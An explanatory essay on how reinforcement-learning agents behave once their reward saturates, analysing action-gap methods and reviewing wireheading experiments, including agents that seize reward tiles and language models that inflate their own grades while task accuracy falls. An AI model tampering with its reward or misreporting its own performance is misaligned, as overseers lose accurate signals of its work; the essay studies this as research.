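Adam can take almost the same size step for two gradients even when one is 100 times smaller than the other. An agent trained with it could therefore keep changing its value estimates noticeably when its TD errors are tiny. When actions are tied, these changes might be enough to keep the greedy action switching. This is an inference from how Adam works. Schaul and colleagues compared optimisers on Catch, but not under a constant reward.

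I suspect churn in a saturated network would fall far below the rates on Atari, but it might not reach zero while learning continues with this kind of optimiser. Reducing the learning rate to zero would stop the churn. Continued exploration would probably help sustain it.

#### One action everywhere

If the reward is constant, the correct output is 100 in every state, so the network also has less need to distinguish between states. It could output 100 regardless of its input. The greedy action would then be the same in every state, and any update that changed it would change it everywhere.

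R2D2 showed this pattern on the game Skiing, which it failed to learn. In each batch of 2,560 states, the greedy action changed either in all of them or in none. Schaul and colleagues take this to mean that the values hardly depended on the state. A saturated robot in this condition might carry boxes for an hour regardless of what was around it and then, after one update, start waiting everywhere. Whether constant reward would push a trained network that far is unknown. The network starts with features it learned for its original task, and matching a constant target doesn't force it to discard them.

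### A network that has stopped learning

Developers often train a network and freeze its weights before using it. Its value estimates for each state then stay fixed, so there is no churn. Where actions are equally good, the network always picks the one that its leftover errors make look best. That action can differ from state to state, even between states that look alike to a person.

A frozen greedy agent follows a fixed rule, but it isn't necessarily idle. If the greedy action at the shelf is to roll to the door, and the greedy action at the door is to roll back, the robot shuttles between them forever. In any environment with finitely many states and no randomness, the agent must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from there it repeats the same loop. The robot is idle if that loop is a single state where it waits, and it stays active if the loop is longer.

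Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN without random moves and with an acting network that stayed frozen for 120,000 frames at a time. Performance collapsed in most games because the agent no longer gathered varied enough experience. Researchers often keep some randomness when they evaluate a trained network too. In one evaluation, van Hasselt and colleagues had the agent act at random with probability 0.05, which would occasionally break it out of any loop it was stuck in.

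#### Different training runs, different habits

If errors determine a frozen network's choices at a tie, training the same agent twice could produce quite different behavior. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using ordinary tasks where separately trained policies can behave differently even when their returns are similar. Under a constant reward, the returns would be identical, so comparing them would not reveal the difference.

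Their solution is to act more randomly where the estimates are less reliable. For softmax policies, they take the largest difference between two runs' estimates of any action's value and divide it by a constant $\kappa$. They prove that if both runs use the same temperature, and it is at least this high, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most $2\kappa$. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

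Suppose an agent from one run values carrying at 100.2 and waiting at 100.0, and an agent from another run has the two values reversed. If both were greedy, they would always choose opposite actions. The largest difference between their values for the same action is 0.2, so with $\kappa = 0.1$ the temperature is 2. The first agent then carries 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. The divergence between their policies is about 0.005, well under the limit of 0.2.

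A run normally has no access to another run's estimates, so Hussing and colleagues use the disagreement between two value networks inside the same agent as a substitute. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude and cut the variance in returns by around half, though the agents learned somewhat more slowly. These tasks have continuous actions and ordinary rewards, so the results don't directly measure what happens when all actions are equally good.

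In the example, the two robots become statistically alike because both act almost at random. Each carries about half the time and waits the rest, so both keep moving. As their value networks come to agree, the temperature falls to a set minimum. If the remaining difference in estimated value between carrying and waiting is small compared with that minimum, the robots stay close to an even split. Otherwise, each returns to its own arbitrary preference.

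## Do methods that widen action gaps give the agent a preference?

Methods that widen action gaps don't give the agent a reason to prefer one of several equally rewarding actions. Researchers built them to stop small errors from reversing the order of two actions that really differ, and at an exact tie there is no real difference to enlarge. The network's choice there depends on the errors left in its value estimates. Several of the methods keep an action that is ahead by accident ahead for longer, which makes the agent's choice steadier but no better justified.

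### Valuing an action as a habit

An ordinary action value assumes that the agent takes the action once and behaves optimally afterwards. *Increasing the Action Gap* illustrates the problem with an agent that faces an endless supply of cake. Eating pays 1, but half the time it moves the agent for good to a bad state worth $-2(1+\epsilon)/\gamma$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Abstaining pays 0 and changes nothing, so abstaining forever is worth 0. Eating once and then abstaining is worth

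$$1 + \gamma\left(\tfrac12 \times 0 - \tfrac12 \times \frac{2(1+\epsilon)}{\gamma}\right) = -\epsilon$$

The action gap is only $\epsilon$, so an error of that size can make a greedy agent eat at every opportunity. The value of always eating is $-\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, which is nearly $-2\epsilon$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

The remedy changes the update rule, or operator, that turns one set of estimates into the next. The ordinary Bellman operator is

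$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible next states. The consistent Bellman operator treats one case differently. If the action leaves the agent in the same state, it assumes that the agent takes the same action again:

$$\mathcal{T}_C Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{I}_{s' \ne s}\max_b Q(s',b) + \mathbb{I}_{s'=s}\,Q(s,a)\big]$$

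The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the warehouse robot before it tampers with its reward, waiting is now worth $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$ instead of 9.2, because the value is calculated as if the robot keeps waiting. Carrying is still worth 10, so the gap grows from 0.8 to 8.

After the robot rewires its reward, waiting forever gives a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 10, the same as carrying. Assuming that the agent repeats its action changes nothing here, because every repetition gives the same reward.

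*Increasing the Action Gap* tested the consistent operator on a simulated bicycle that the agent had to balance and ride to a goal 1 km away. The agent chose an action every hundredth of a second, so each action had little effect and the action gaps were small. Policies from the consistent operator learned to balance and to reach the goal earlier than policies from the ordinary operator, which at first produced policies that circled the goal forever.

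### Advantage learning

The consistent operator has an effect only where an action can leave the state unchanged. Advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1999, drops that restriction. In the version that *Increasing the Action Gap* uses, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}_{AL}Q(s,a) = \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \alpha\,\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $V(s)$ is the highest estimate in the state and $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each action loses a share $\alpha$ of the amount by which it trails the leader. The leader trails by nothing and loses nothing.

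The paper proves that the rule is optimality-preserving, meaning that the highest value converges to the correct one and suboptimal actions stay below it. The rule is also gap-increasing, meaning that the final gaps are at least as large as the true ones. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* cites a more exact result by Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, who showed in 2017 that each gap converges to the true gap divided by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, each gap converges to ten times the true gap.

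The Atari results made the method well known. *Increasing the Action Gap* changed only DQN's learning rule and trained it for 100 million frames on each of 60 games, with ten runs per game. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. In a second experiment of 200 million frames, the median improvement across games was 8.4% and the mean 27.0%. The score rose from about 6,100 to 12,900 on Asterix but hardly changed on Pong, which DQN already played almost perfectly.

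### What happens at a tie

Suppose actions A and B earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, but A's estimated value is higher by $g$. Their ordinary targets are equal. Advantage learning subtracts $\alpha g$ from B's target and nothing from A's, so the gap is $\alpha g$ after one iteration and $\alpha^k g$ after $k$ iterations. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it halves about every seven iterations and shrinks toward zero. This agrees with the general result that advantage learning multiplies the true gap by ten at this $\alpha$, because the true gap here is zero.

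The ordinary operator would have removed the lead in one iteration. Advantage learning therefore prolongs an accidental preference but does not create one.

A network's errors can keep the lead alive. Suppose that each time the network fits its targets, it raises A relative to B by a constant $b$, perhaps because it saw more examples of A. The lead then follows $g \leftarrow \alpha g + b$ and settles at

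$$g = \frac{b}{1-\alpha}$$

which is $10b$ at $\alpha = 0.9$. A bias of 0.02 produces a gap of 0.2, and the robot will look as though it has a definite preference for carrying.

Errors that vary at random have a different effect. If each iteration adds a fresh Gaussian error with a mean of zero, the ordinary operator forgets the previous error completely, so each action has an even chance of leading every time. Advantage learning carries most of the old lead forward, and the order reverses less often. With two tied actions, the probability that the leader changes from one iteration to the next is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$:

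| $\alpha$ | Accidental lead left after 10 iterations | Lead from a constant bias $b$ | Chance per iteration that the leader changes, random errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $b$ | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | $2b$ | 33% |
| 0.9 | 35% | $10b$ | 14% |
| 0.99 | 90% | $100b$ | 4.5% |

When both kinds of error are present, widening the action gap can turn a slight preference into an almost fixed one. If the constant bias is half the standard deviation of the random errors, the favoured action leads in about 69% of iterations under the ordinary operator and about 99% at $\alpha = 0.9$.

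In the Atari version of the method, one iteration lasts 10,000 time steps, because DQN computes its targets, and the subtraction, from an older copy of the network that it refreshes at that interval. If the network fits its targets well between refreshes, an accidental lead takes roughly 66,000 steps to halve, or a little over an hour of play.

#### Real gaps and biased errors

If B is truly worse than A by $d$ but the network is biased in B's favour by $b$, A's lead over B settles at $(d-b)/(1-\alpha)$. Advantage learning multiplies the real difference and the bias by the same factor, so when the bias is larger, it makes the wrong choice steadier instead of correcting it. It does help against errors that vary from one iteration to the next, and at $\alpha = 0.9$ a real gap stands out from them about 4.4 times as clearly.

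A wider action gap matters for a saturated agent that can still lose its reward. Choosing an action with a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 of permanent loss lowers its expected return by about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Advantage learning enlarges that gap to about 0.1, which gives the agent a better chance of detecting the risk despite fluctuating errors. If a ceiling has removed the difference from the targets, the method can't restore it, because it scales a gap that is now zero.

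#### Old habits last longer

A robot trained with advantage learning has wider action gaps when its reward first saturates. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, it values carrying at 10 and waiting at 2. Once it has rewired its reward, the correct gap is zero, but the robot can learn this only by choosing to wait.

With ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the ordinary rule took about 400 steps to reduce the gap to 0.1. Advantage learning subtracts $0.9$ times the gap from the target for waiting, so each wait closes only 1% of the gap instead of 10%. The gap also starts larger, at 8, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 8,700 steps. An observer could easily conclude that the robot still cares about boxes, but the gap remains only because its estimates update slowly.

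### Fewer changes of greedy action

The churn experiments support the idea that wider learned gaps make the agent's choice of action more stable. Schaul and colleagues suspected that small action gaps contributed to policy churn, because a small error can then change which action ranks highest. When they trained DQN with advantage learning, the gaps grew and churn fell substantially. The agent still learned without random exploratory moves, so the remaining churn was enough for exploration.

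These were ordinary Atari games, which contain both ties and states with real gaps. Advantage learning would reduce churn in both, so the result is not evidence that the agent had found good reasons for its choices. In the tie calculation, the leading action changes about a third as often at $\alpha = 0.9$ as under the ordinary operator, even though the true gap is always zero.

### Can a tied action stay undervalued?

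An agent needs only one best action to act optimally, so a method could in principle permanently break a tie by lowering the values of the other tied actions. *Increasing the Action Gap* notes that when several actions are optimal, its guarantee that an action's value will eventually be correct covers only one of them.

The paper's example is the "1-lazy" operator, which leaves an estimate unchanged if the new target lies between the estimate and the current highest value. Suppose the saturated robot values carrying at 10 and waiting at 4. The target for waiting is 10, which is no higher than the current highest value, so the operator leaves the estimate at 4 forever. The robot always carries boxes because of where its estimates happened to start, though its policy is still optimal.

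This preference at a tie lasts, but only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1, and the paper's main theorem requires $\alpha$ to be less than 1. That theorem covers any operator whose result never exceeds the ordinary target and never falls below it by more than $\alpha$ times the action's shortfall. If a tied action still trails by $h$ after the highest value has converged, its ordinary target is the correct value and the operator can subtract at most $\alpha h$, so each iteration multiplies the shortfall by at most $\alpha$. In exact arithmetic, every operator that meets the theorem's conditions therefore eventually gives all tied actions the same value. The paper's note could be stated more strongly for these operators.

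### Persistent advantage learning

When an agent makes many decisions per second, switching between actions all the time can be a nuisance. Persistent advantage learning encourages it to repeat itself:

$$\mathcal{T}_{PAL}Q(s,a) = \max\big\{\mathcal{T}_{AL}Q(s,a),\; R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s',a)\big\}$$

The second term is the value of taking the action now and repeating it at the next step. If this value exceeds the advantage-learning target, it replaces the target, so an action with a high estimated value in the next state is penalized less, or not at all, in the current one.

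When actions are tied, the effect depends on whether neighbouring states favour the same action. Suppose a saturated robot shuttles between a shelf and a door, and can drive forwards or in reverse. Both actions take it to the other place and give a reward of 1, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ every action has a value of 10. Let $\alpha$ be 0.9, and suppose that in each place one action's estimated value happens to be 1 higher than the other's.

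If forwards leads at both the shelf and the door, reverse has a value of 9 in both places. At the shelf, advantage learning gives reverse a target of $10 - 0.9 = 9.1$, and the repeat term gives the same target, $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, so the lead of forwards falls to 0.9, as it would under advantage learning alone.

If forwards leads at the shelf but reverse leads at the door, the repeat term for reverse at the shelf is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Reverse therefore gets no penalty there, and forwards loses its lead in one iteration. Reverse loses its lead at the door in the same way.

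Accidental leads therefore last if neighbouring states share a leader and otherwise vanish. If the errors are constant, a bias $b$ towards the same action in both states grows to $10b$, while biases in opposite directions stay at $b$. A saturated robot trained this way would tend to drive in one direction for long stretches. If all the estimates are exactly equal, however, the repeat term is equal too, and the agent has no preference for repeating an action.

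In the first Atari experiment, persistent advantage learning beat DQN on 35 of the 60 games and did worse on one. It beat plain advantage learning on 16 and lost to it on six.

### Clipped advantage learning

Early in training, the action with the highest estimated value is often not the best one, and advantage learning then penalises the best action. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* shows that this slows learning on a walk along 11 states. The best policy is always to move left, towards a reward of 3 at the far end, but the states on the right give a reward of 1 and most of those on the left give −1. The ordinary operator found the best policy after 78 iterations, and advantage learning found it after 138.

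The proposed fix applies the penalty only to actions that are close behind the leader, meaning those for which

$$V(s) - Q(s,a) \;\le\; (1-c)\,\big(V(s) - Q_l\big)$$

Here $Q_l$ is a lower bound on the values and $c$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Every other action gets the ordinary target. On the walk, the clipped version reached the best policy after 113 iterations, with an average gap of 15.7, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary operator and 163 for advantage learning. On six small games, the clipped version improved on DQN's score by an average of 46%, and the unclipped version did so by 20%.

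Clipping makes little difference at a tie, because tied actions have values close to the highest one. Suppose a saturated agent's values are near 100, $Q_l$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.9. An action then receives the full penalty unless its value is more than 10 below the highest. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a constant bias of 0.5 builds up to a gap of 5, which is too small to trigger clipping.

A bias of 2 would have produced a lead of 20 without clipping. With it, the lead rises from 2 to 10.4 over seven iterations and crosses the threshold. The penalty then switches off, the lead drops back to 2, and the cycle starts again. Clipping limits how strongly the estimates favour an arbitrary action, but the agent still takes that action throughout because its lead never reaches zero.

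### Learning values on a logarithmic scale

Van Seijen and colleagues attribute poor learning at low discount factors to differences in gap size between states, rather than to small gaps themselves. Suppose a reward of 1 is available and a wrong move delays it by two steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the action gap is 0.19 if the reward is immediate and about 0.001 if the reward is 50 steps away. A network has to be nearly 200 times as accurate in the distant state to choose correctly.

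Logarithmic Q-learning, introduced by van Seijen and colleagues, stores each value after passing it through

$$f(x) = c\,\ln(x + \gamma^k) + d$$

To update an estimate, the agent converts the next state's stored value back to the ordinary scale, discounts it and adds the reward. It then converts the result to the logarithmic scale and moves the stored estimate towards that number. The constants $c$ and $d$ scale and shift the stored values, while $\gamma^k$ is roughly the smallest value that the scale can represent accurately. In the example, a two-step delay multiplies the value by 0.81 in both states, so the stored gap is about 0.21 in each when $c = 1$ and $\gamma^k$ is negligible.

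Storing action values as logarithms helps when the values are small and spread over many orders of magnitude, but a saturated agent's values are large and close together. Missing one reward out of a constant stream reduces an action's value from $V$ to $\gamma V$, so the logarithms differ by $-\ln\gamma$. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 100 and 99, and their logarithms differ by about 0.01. An error of 0.5 in each value is needed to hide the difference on the ordinary scale, but an error of 0.005 is enough on the logarithmic scale.

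Van Seijen and colleagues' Atari agent, LogDQN, used $\gamma = 0.96$, $k = 100$ and $c = 0.5$. A constant reward of 1 is then worth 25, and a gap of 1 has these sizes on the stored scale:

| Ordinary values | Stored gap |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.34 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.053 |
| 24 and 25 | 0.020 |

On the stored scale, the same loss is about 100 times smaller at the top of the range than at the bottom. Whether this makes it harder to learn depends on how large the network's errors are on that scale. Of the discount factors tested on Atari, LogDQN performed best at $\gamma = 0.96$ and DQN at 0.99.

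It also matters whether the agent loses a reward or receives a penalty. LogDQN learns positive and negative rewards in two value functions and subtracts one from the other to choose an action. If jogging the wire gives a saturated agent 0 instead of 1, the difference appears at the top of the positive function, where gaps are compressed. If jogging the wire adds a penalty of −1, the difference appears at the bottom of the negative function, where a gap of 1 is stored as 2.05.

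Actions with exactly equal values stay tied after the conversion, since equal values have equal logarithms. But the simplest version of the method would make the agent prefer one of two equally good actions if their returns varied by different amounts. Suppose one action always returns 10 and another returns 5 or 15 with equal probability. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10 for the first and about 8.7 for the second, so the agent would choose the first. Van Seijen and colleagues treat this as an error. They add a small step of averaging on the ordinary scale, which removes the distortion if the step size shrinks to zero. A fully saturated agent receives a constant reward, so its returns do not vary and it would not acquire this preference.

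### Sharing value between actions

The mean-expansion layer changes how a network represents its values. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, add it after the usual output of a Q-network. If that output is a list of numbers $z$, one for each of $n$ actions, the layer adds $k$ times their average to each:

$$Q(s,a) = z_a + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{a'} z_{a'}$$

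With $k = 2$, outputs of 3 and 1 have an average of 2, so the layer adds 4 to each and produces values of 7 and 5. The gap is 2 before and after. Outputs of 3 and 3 become 9 and 9, so they are still tied.

The layer is meant to speed up learning when all the actions in a state share a large common value, and a saturated agent is the extreme case. At $k = 4$, four actions worth 100 each need outputs of only 20. Nagarajan and colleagues report that on 57 Atari games, DQN with the layer matched plain DQN's best overall score after about 40% of the training time. It also overestimated its returns less in every game.

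In most of the games the layer increased the relative action gap, which is the gap divided by the size of the average value. Because the layer also made the values smaller, the ratio could have risen without any change in the gap. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an earlier agent that had an average value of 15 and an average gap of 0.04 on Seaquest. If that value had fallen to 10 and the gap had stayed the same, the relative gap would have risen by half. They consider the mechanism behind the layer's effect on gaps unclear.

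When actions tie in a table of values, the layer can have the opposite effect. In the earlier single-state example, the estimates start at 0 and a greedy agent repeats A forever. B's estimate never changes, so ordinary Q-learning ends with a false gap of 100.

With the layer at $k = 2$, each update raises A's estimate by five times the ordinary amount and B's by four times. A's estimate passes 50 after 139 steps instead of 693, and the two estimates approach 100 and 80. The false gap is 20 instead of 100 because B's estimate rises four-fifths as much as A's. But A's estimate is higher from the first update on, so a greedy agent never tries B.

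## What have agents done after reaching maximum reward in experiments?

Researchers have built several agents that tamper with their own reward, but few of these agents can then stop working for it. For some agents, such as the rewired warehouse robot, one act of tampering sets the reward to its maximum permanently, whatever they do next. Others have to keep repeating some action to maintain the maximum, as the rats with electrodes had to keep pressing a lever.

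Action gaps collapse only when an agent keeps receiving the maximum reward whatever it does. If it has to keep tampering to get that reward, it loses reward whenever it stops. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves this for an agent that earns 1 whenever it tampers and at most $r_{task}$ when it works honestly. The value of tampering exceeds the value of honest work by at least $1 - r_{task}$ in every state, whatever the discount factor. If honest work earns at most 0.2, the gap is at least 0.8, so the agent has a strong reason to keep tampering.

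### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with a reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total discomfort, called the drive, is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the amount by which it falls:

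$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2$$

The drive starts at 0.75. The rewards over an episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. An agent therefore can't collect more than 0.75 in total from its needs, and discounting doesn't raise this limit.

The agents also had a task. In DoorKey, a small grid world, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, for a reward of up to 1. In KeyCorridor, they had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. One of the seven actions, "done", normally has no effect in either task, but in some runs Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, so choosing it at the start of an episode immediately gave the agent the full 0.75.

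With this reset action, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved KeyCorridor in none of 20 runs, compared with all 20 without it. Agents could have earned more by finishing the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sampled layouts per task, Metoyer found a route that used reset once or twice, reached the goal and returned at least 1.46.

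#### What the satisfied agents did

An agent could have collected the full 0.75 while standing still, by pressing reset at every step. The DoorKey agents didn't do this. Depending on the settings, they got hold of the key in 73–92% of episodes, but they left the door shut in about 85%, and their episodes ran almost to the time limit. Their choices were close to random, as measured by policy entropy, which is 1.946 when all seven actions are equally likely:

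| Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalisation | Share of steps on reset | Policy entropy | Average drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 6.1% | 1.878 | 0.035 |
| 1/160 | Off | 9.6% | 1.935 | 0.018 |
| 1/40 | On | 27.0% | 1.844 | 0.023 |
| 1/40 | Off | 18.9% | 1.934 | 0.043 |

An agent choosing actions uniformly at random would press reset on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents pressed it less often than that when their needs grew slowly and more often when their needs grew quickly. They kept the drive far below its starting value of 0.75 throughout.

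The agents came closest to idleness after 200,000 of the two million training steps, when the median agent with normalisation on and fast-growing needs pressed reset on 71% of steps. That share later fell to 27%.

Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that a nearly random agent already collects most of the available relief, so it learns little from its needs except when to press reset, while the goal reward is too rare for it to notice. A rough calculation supports the first part. This assumes that the agent presses reset at random on one step in seven and that nothing else relieves its needs. With the slower growth rate, its average drive after the first press is about 0.01, and it collects roughly nine-tenths of the 0.75. With the faster rate, its average drive is about 0.14, so it has more to gain from pressing often.

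With a penalty of 0.1 each time the agent tampered, all 20 runs solved DoorKey, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 did. In a simplified version of the task with slowly growing needs, the best policy gained only 0.012 from being able to tamper. The reset action was therefore worth almost nothing to an agent that planned well, but it stopped most of the learning agents from solving the task.

#### Why this doesn't test a tie

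Needs start growing again immediately after the reset action, so the agents do not stay at maximum reward. Just after a press, at the slower growth rate, one step without pressing raises the drive by about 0.0001, and ten steps raise it by about 0.012. If relief were the only reward, pressing now and pressing slightly later would be almost equally rewarding.

But the goal was still there and worth more than anything the agents were getting. I estimate that wasting one step on the way to it reduces the return by about 0.01, because the reward arrives later and is slightly smaller. The true differences in value between actions were small but not zero, and the agents lost most of the available return by ignoring them at every step. They still had something to learn, so their behaviour is evidence of a failure to learn rather than of indifference.

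The learning algorithm also matters. Metoyer used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains one network to output a probability for each action and another to estimate the value of each state. PPO doesn't estimate action values, so there were no learned gaps between them to record. Metoyer's version also included a small bonus for random behaviour, as PPO commonly does. Some of the randomness may come from this bonus, which Metoyer kept at a fixed size and names as the setting most likely to matter.

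The comparison of solved runs is strong evidence for the one algorithm and two small tasks it covers, because Metoyer wrote down the predictions before training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. However, the analysis of how low the agents kept their drive was added after training.

#### Repetition without satisfaction

Some agents without the reset action got stuck in a loop. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey runs ended with agents that repeatedly picked up objects or toggled doors. In replays of agents trained at a faster rate of 1/20, picking up and dropping made up 48–63% of all actions. These agents were far from maximum reward. Their reward from needs was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because relieving one need left the other two almost at their limits. Such a loop is therefore not evidence that an agent is satisfied.

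### Agents that got the maximum free

The clearest case of an agent receiving maximum reward whatever it does is a demonstration in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that presents approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser. The agent searches a grid for a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward. It assigns a probability to each possible location of the dispenser and updates these probabilities as it explores. To choose an action, it simulates many possible futures up to six steps ahead and compares their total rewards.

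Aslanides added a tile that replaces every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript handles reliably, about $10^{16}$. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile came within six steps, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards, according to the illustration's caption, the agent "loses interest in doing anything useful, as every action is bliss".

Every action earned the same reward after the takeover, so the experiment created the conditions for action gaps to collapse. Aslanides reports neither the action values nor how often the agent took each action. The caption describes a loss of purpose, which could mean that the agent wandered or that it stopped.

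The agent's design suggests that it would wander. Once every reward is the same, all simulated futures of equal length have the same total, so the usual sampling error disappears and the actions should tie exactly unless rounding separates them. For values around $10^{16}$, rounding errors could be as large as a few whole units. If they cancel out, the tie-breaking rule determines which action the agent takes.

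#### A tie that did produce a random walk

In another experiment, Aslanides tested knowledge-seeking agents, which receive no reward from the dispenser and value only what they learn. One of them measured learning by how much its beliefs about the dispenser's location changed. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn, so every action was worth exactly zero. Aslanides's agents choose at random among equally valued actions, so this one went on a random walk.

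The randomly walking agent explored 77% of the grid in 200 steps, which Aslanides attributes at least partly to the walk. Two other knowledge-seeking agents explored about 66% on average. They valued unpredictable observations, so they stayed on the tile of the dispenser, which gave reward at random. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 30 percentage points, so the percentages alone are weak evidence that the walk increased exploration.

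This is the best available observation of an agent at an exact tie, although the tied value was zero, not a maximum. The reward-seeking agents used the same tie-breaking code, and Aslanides says that in one comparison the two kinds of agent were configured identically except for what they valued. It is therefore reasonable to expect that the wireheaded agent also moved at random. An agent that broke ties by taking the first action in its list might instead have kept trying to move into the same wall.

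Aslanides's software also produced an agent that stayed still. The agent started with a high estimated probability that the neighbouring squares were traps, which would give it a penalty of 5 at every step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so the agent waited for the whole simulation, although there were no traps. It stayed still because its estimated value for waiting was much higher than for moving.

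#### Four ways to take over

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the demonstration. "Partially embedded" means that some of the agent's internal parts belong to the world it acts on, so its actions can change them. They compared four versions of the tile, two of which interfere with the reward and two with what the agent observes:

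- The original version overwrites the reward signal itself.
- In the second, the tile changes the function that computes the reward, so that every state pays the maximum.
- The third version overwrites the agent's observations with images of reward dispensers.
- The fourth changes the process that generates observations, so that every location looks like a dispenser.

In the last two versions, changing observations works only because the reward depends on what the agent observes. Majha and colleagues ran the agents on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it.

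In each version, the maximum reward moves with the agent. The picture for the first version shows a gold tile that accompanies the agent "wherever it moves". This wording suggests that the agent kept moving, but Majha and colleagues don't report action counts or action values. The experiments were designed to test whether the agent would take over its reward at all.

The grids give a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into a wall, which could have broken the ties between actions. Overwriting the reward signal removes both penalties. If a penalty survived in one of the other versions, the agent would have a reason to avoid walls, but it would have a reason to rest only if waiting were penalized less than moving. In Aslanides's trap experiment, waiting carried a penalty of 1 per step.

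### Agents that had to keep earning the reward

Ordinary Q-learning would test the idleness claim more directly, because it chooses actions by their learned values. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used it in the game Snake, where a growing snake has to eat seeds without hitting a wall or its own body. They added a second kind of seed, called a drug, that gives more reward than an ordinary seed but makes the snake grow faster, and a longer snake is harder to steer.

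The agent stored its action values in a table that started at zero, explored with an ε-greedy rule and used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. An ordinary seed gave a reward of 20 and added one unit of length. The drug gave 30 and added four units in one version, and gave 120 and added eight in another. Behzadan and colleagues trained each agent 20 times for up to 22,000 iterations and tested it 100 times.

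Agents in a game with a worthless drug scored higher than agents in either game with a rewarding drug. Agents in the games with a rewarding drug ate slightly more drugs than ordinary seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have settled on a mediocre mixture of drugs and seeds.

None of these agents reached a state in which every action gave the same reward. Each seed gave a reward once, every other step gave 0, and hitting a wall ended the game. The reward had to be maintained, because an agent that stopped steering towards seeds would soon have stopped getting any. It also wasn't at a maximum. The paper reports scores and seed counts but no action values.

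The paper's definition of addiction also requires a difference in action values. An agent counts as addicted if the drug leads to a worse future but still has the higher action value. The drug's immediate reward then outweighs the discounted loss, so the agent prefers the drug. A greedy agent with accurate values would maximize its discounted return by eating it.

Behzadan and colleagues derived a reward level that guarantees such a preference. If the drug pays $k$ times as much as a seed, the agent starts with length 4 and the board is 8 by 8, the condition is

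$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > 8^2 - 4 = 60$$

The paper states that its strongest drug, with $k = 6$, meets the condition. Although 6 exceeds $5/0.9$ (about 5.6), $k$ would have to exceed 55 at this discount factor. The agents could still have become addicted, because the condition is sufficient for addiction but not necessary, but the experiment did not test the threshold.

#### Language models that graded themselves

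*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes outputs more likely when they earn more than a running average of recent rewards. The models therefore did not choose by action values. When their own grades set the reward for writing summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. The models had to give themselves a high grade in every round to maintain their reward.

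Once a model gave itself the top grade, the quality of its answer no longer affected its reward. Llama mostly abandoned the task, but Mistral still got 75% of simple arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. The paper suggests that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that nothing pushed Mistral to unlearn arithmetic. If the reward stays constant, REINFORCE's running average of the reward catches up and the updates shrink towards zero, so the model largely keeps whatever habits it has. The warehouse robot that goes on carrying boxes after it rewires its reward is a similar case.

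### What the experiments measured

| Study | How the agent chose | Maximum reward | Behaviour recorded afterwards | Action values or gaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | Learned probabilities (PPO) | Maintained, with a better reward still available | Nearly random, with frequent resets | None; PPO doesn't estimate them |
| Aslanides | Simulated futures | Free | A caption only | None |
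| Majha and colleagues | Simulated futures | Free | Captions only | None |
| Behzadan and colleagues | Learned action values | Not reached; rewards had to be earned | Scores and seeds eaten | None |
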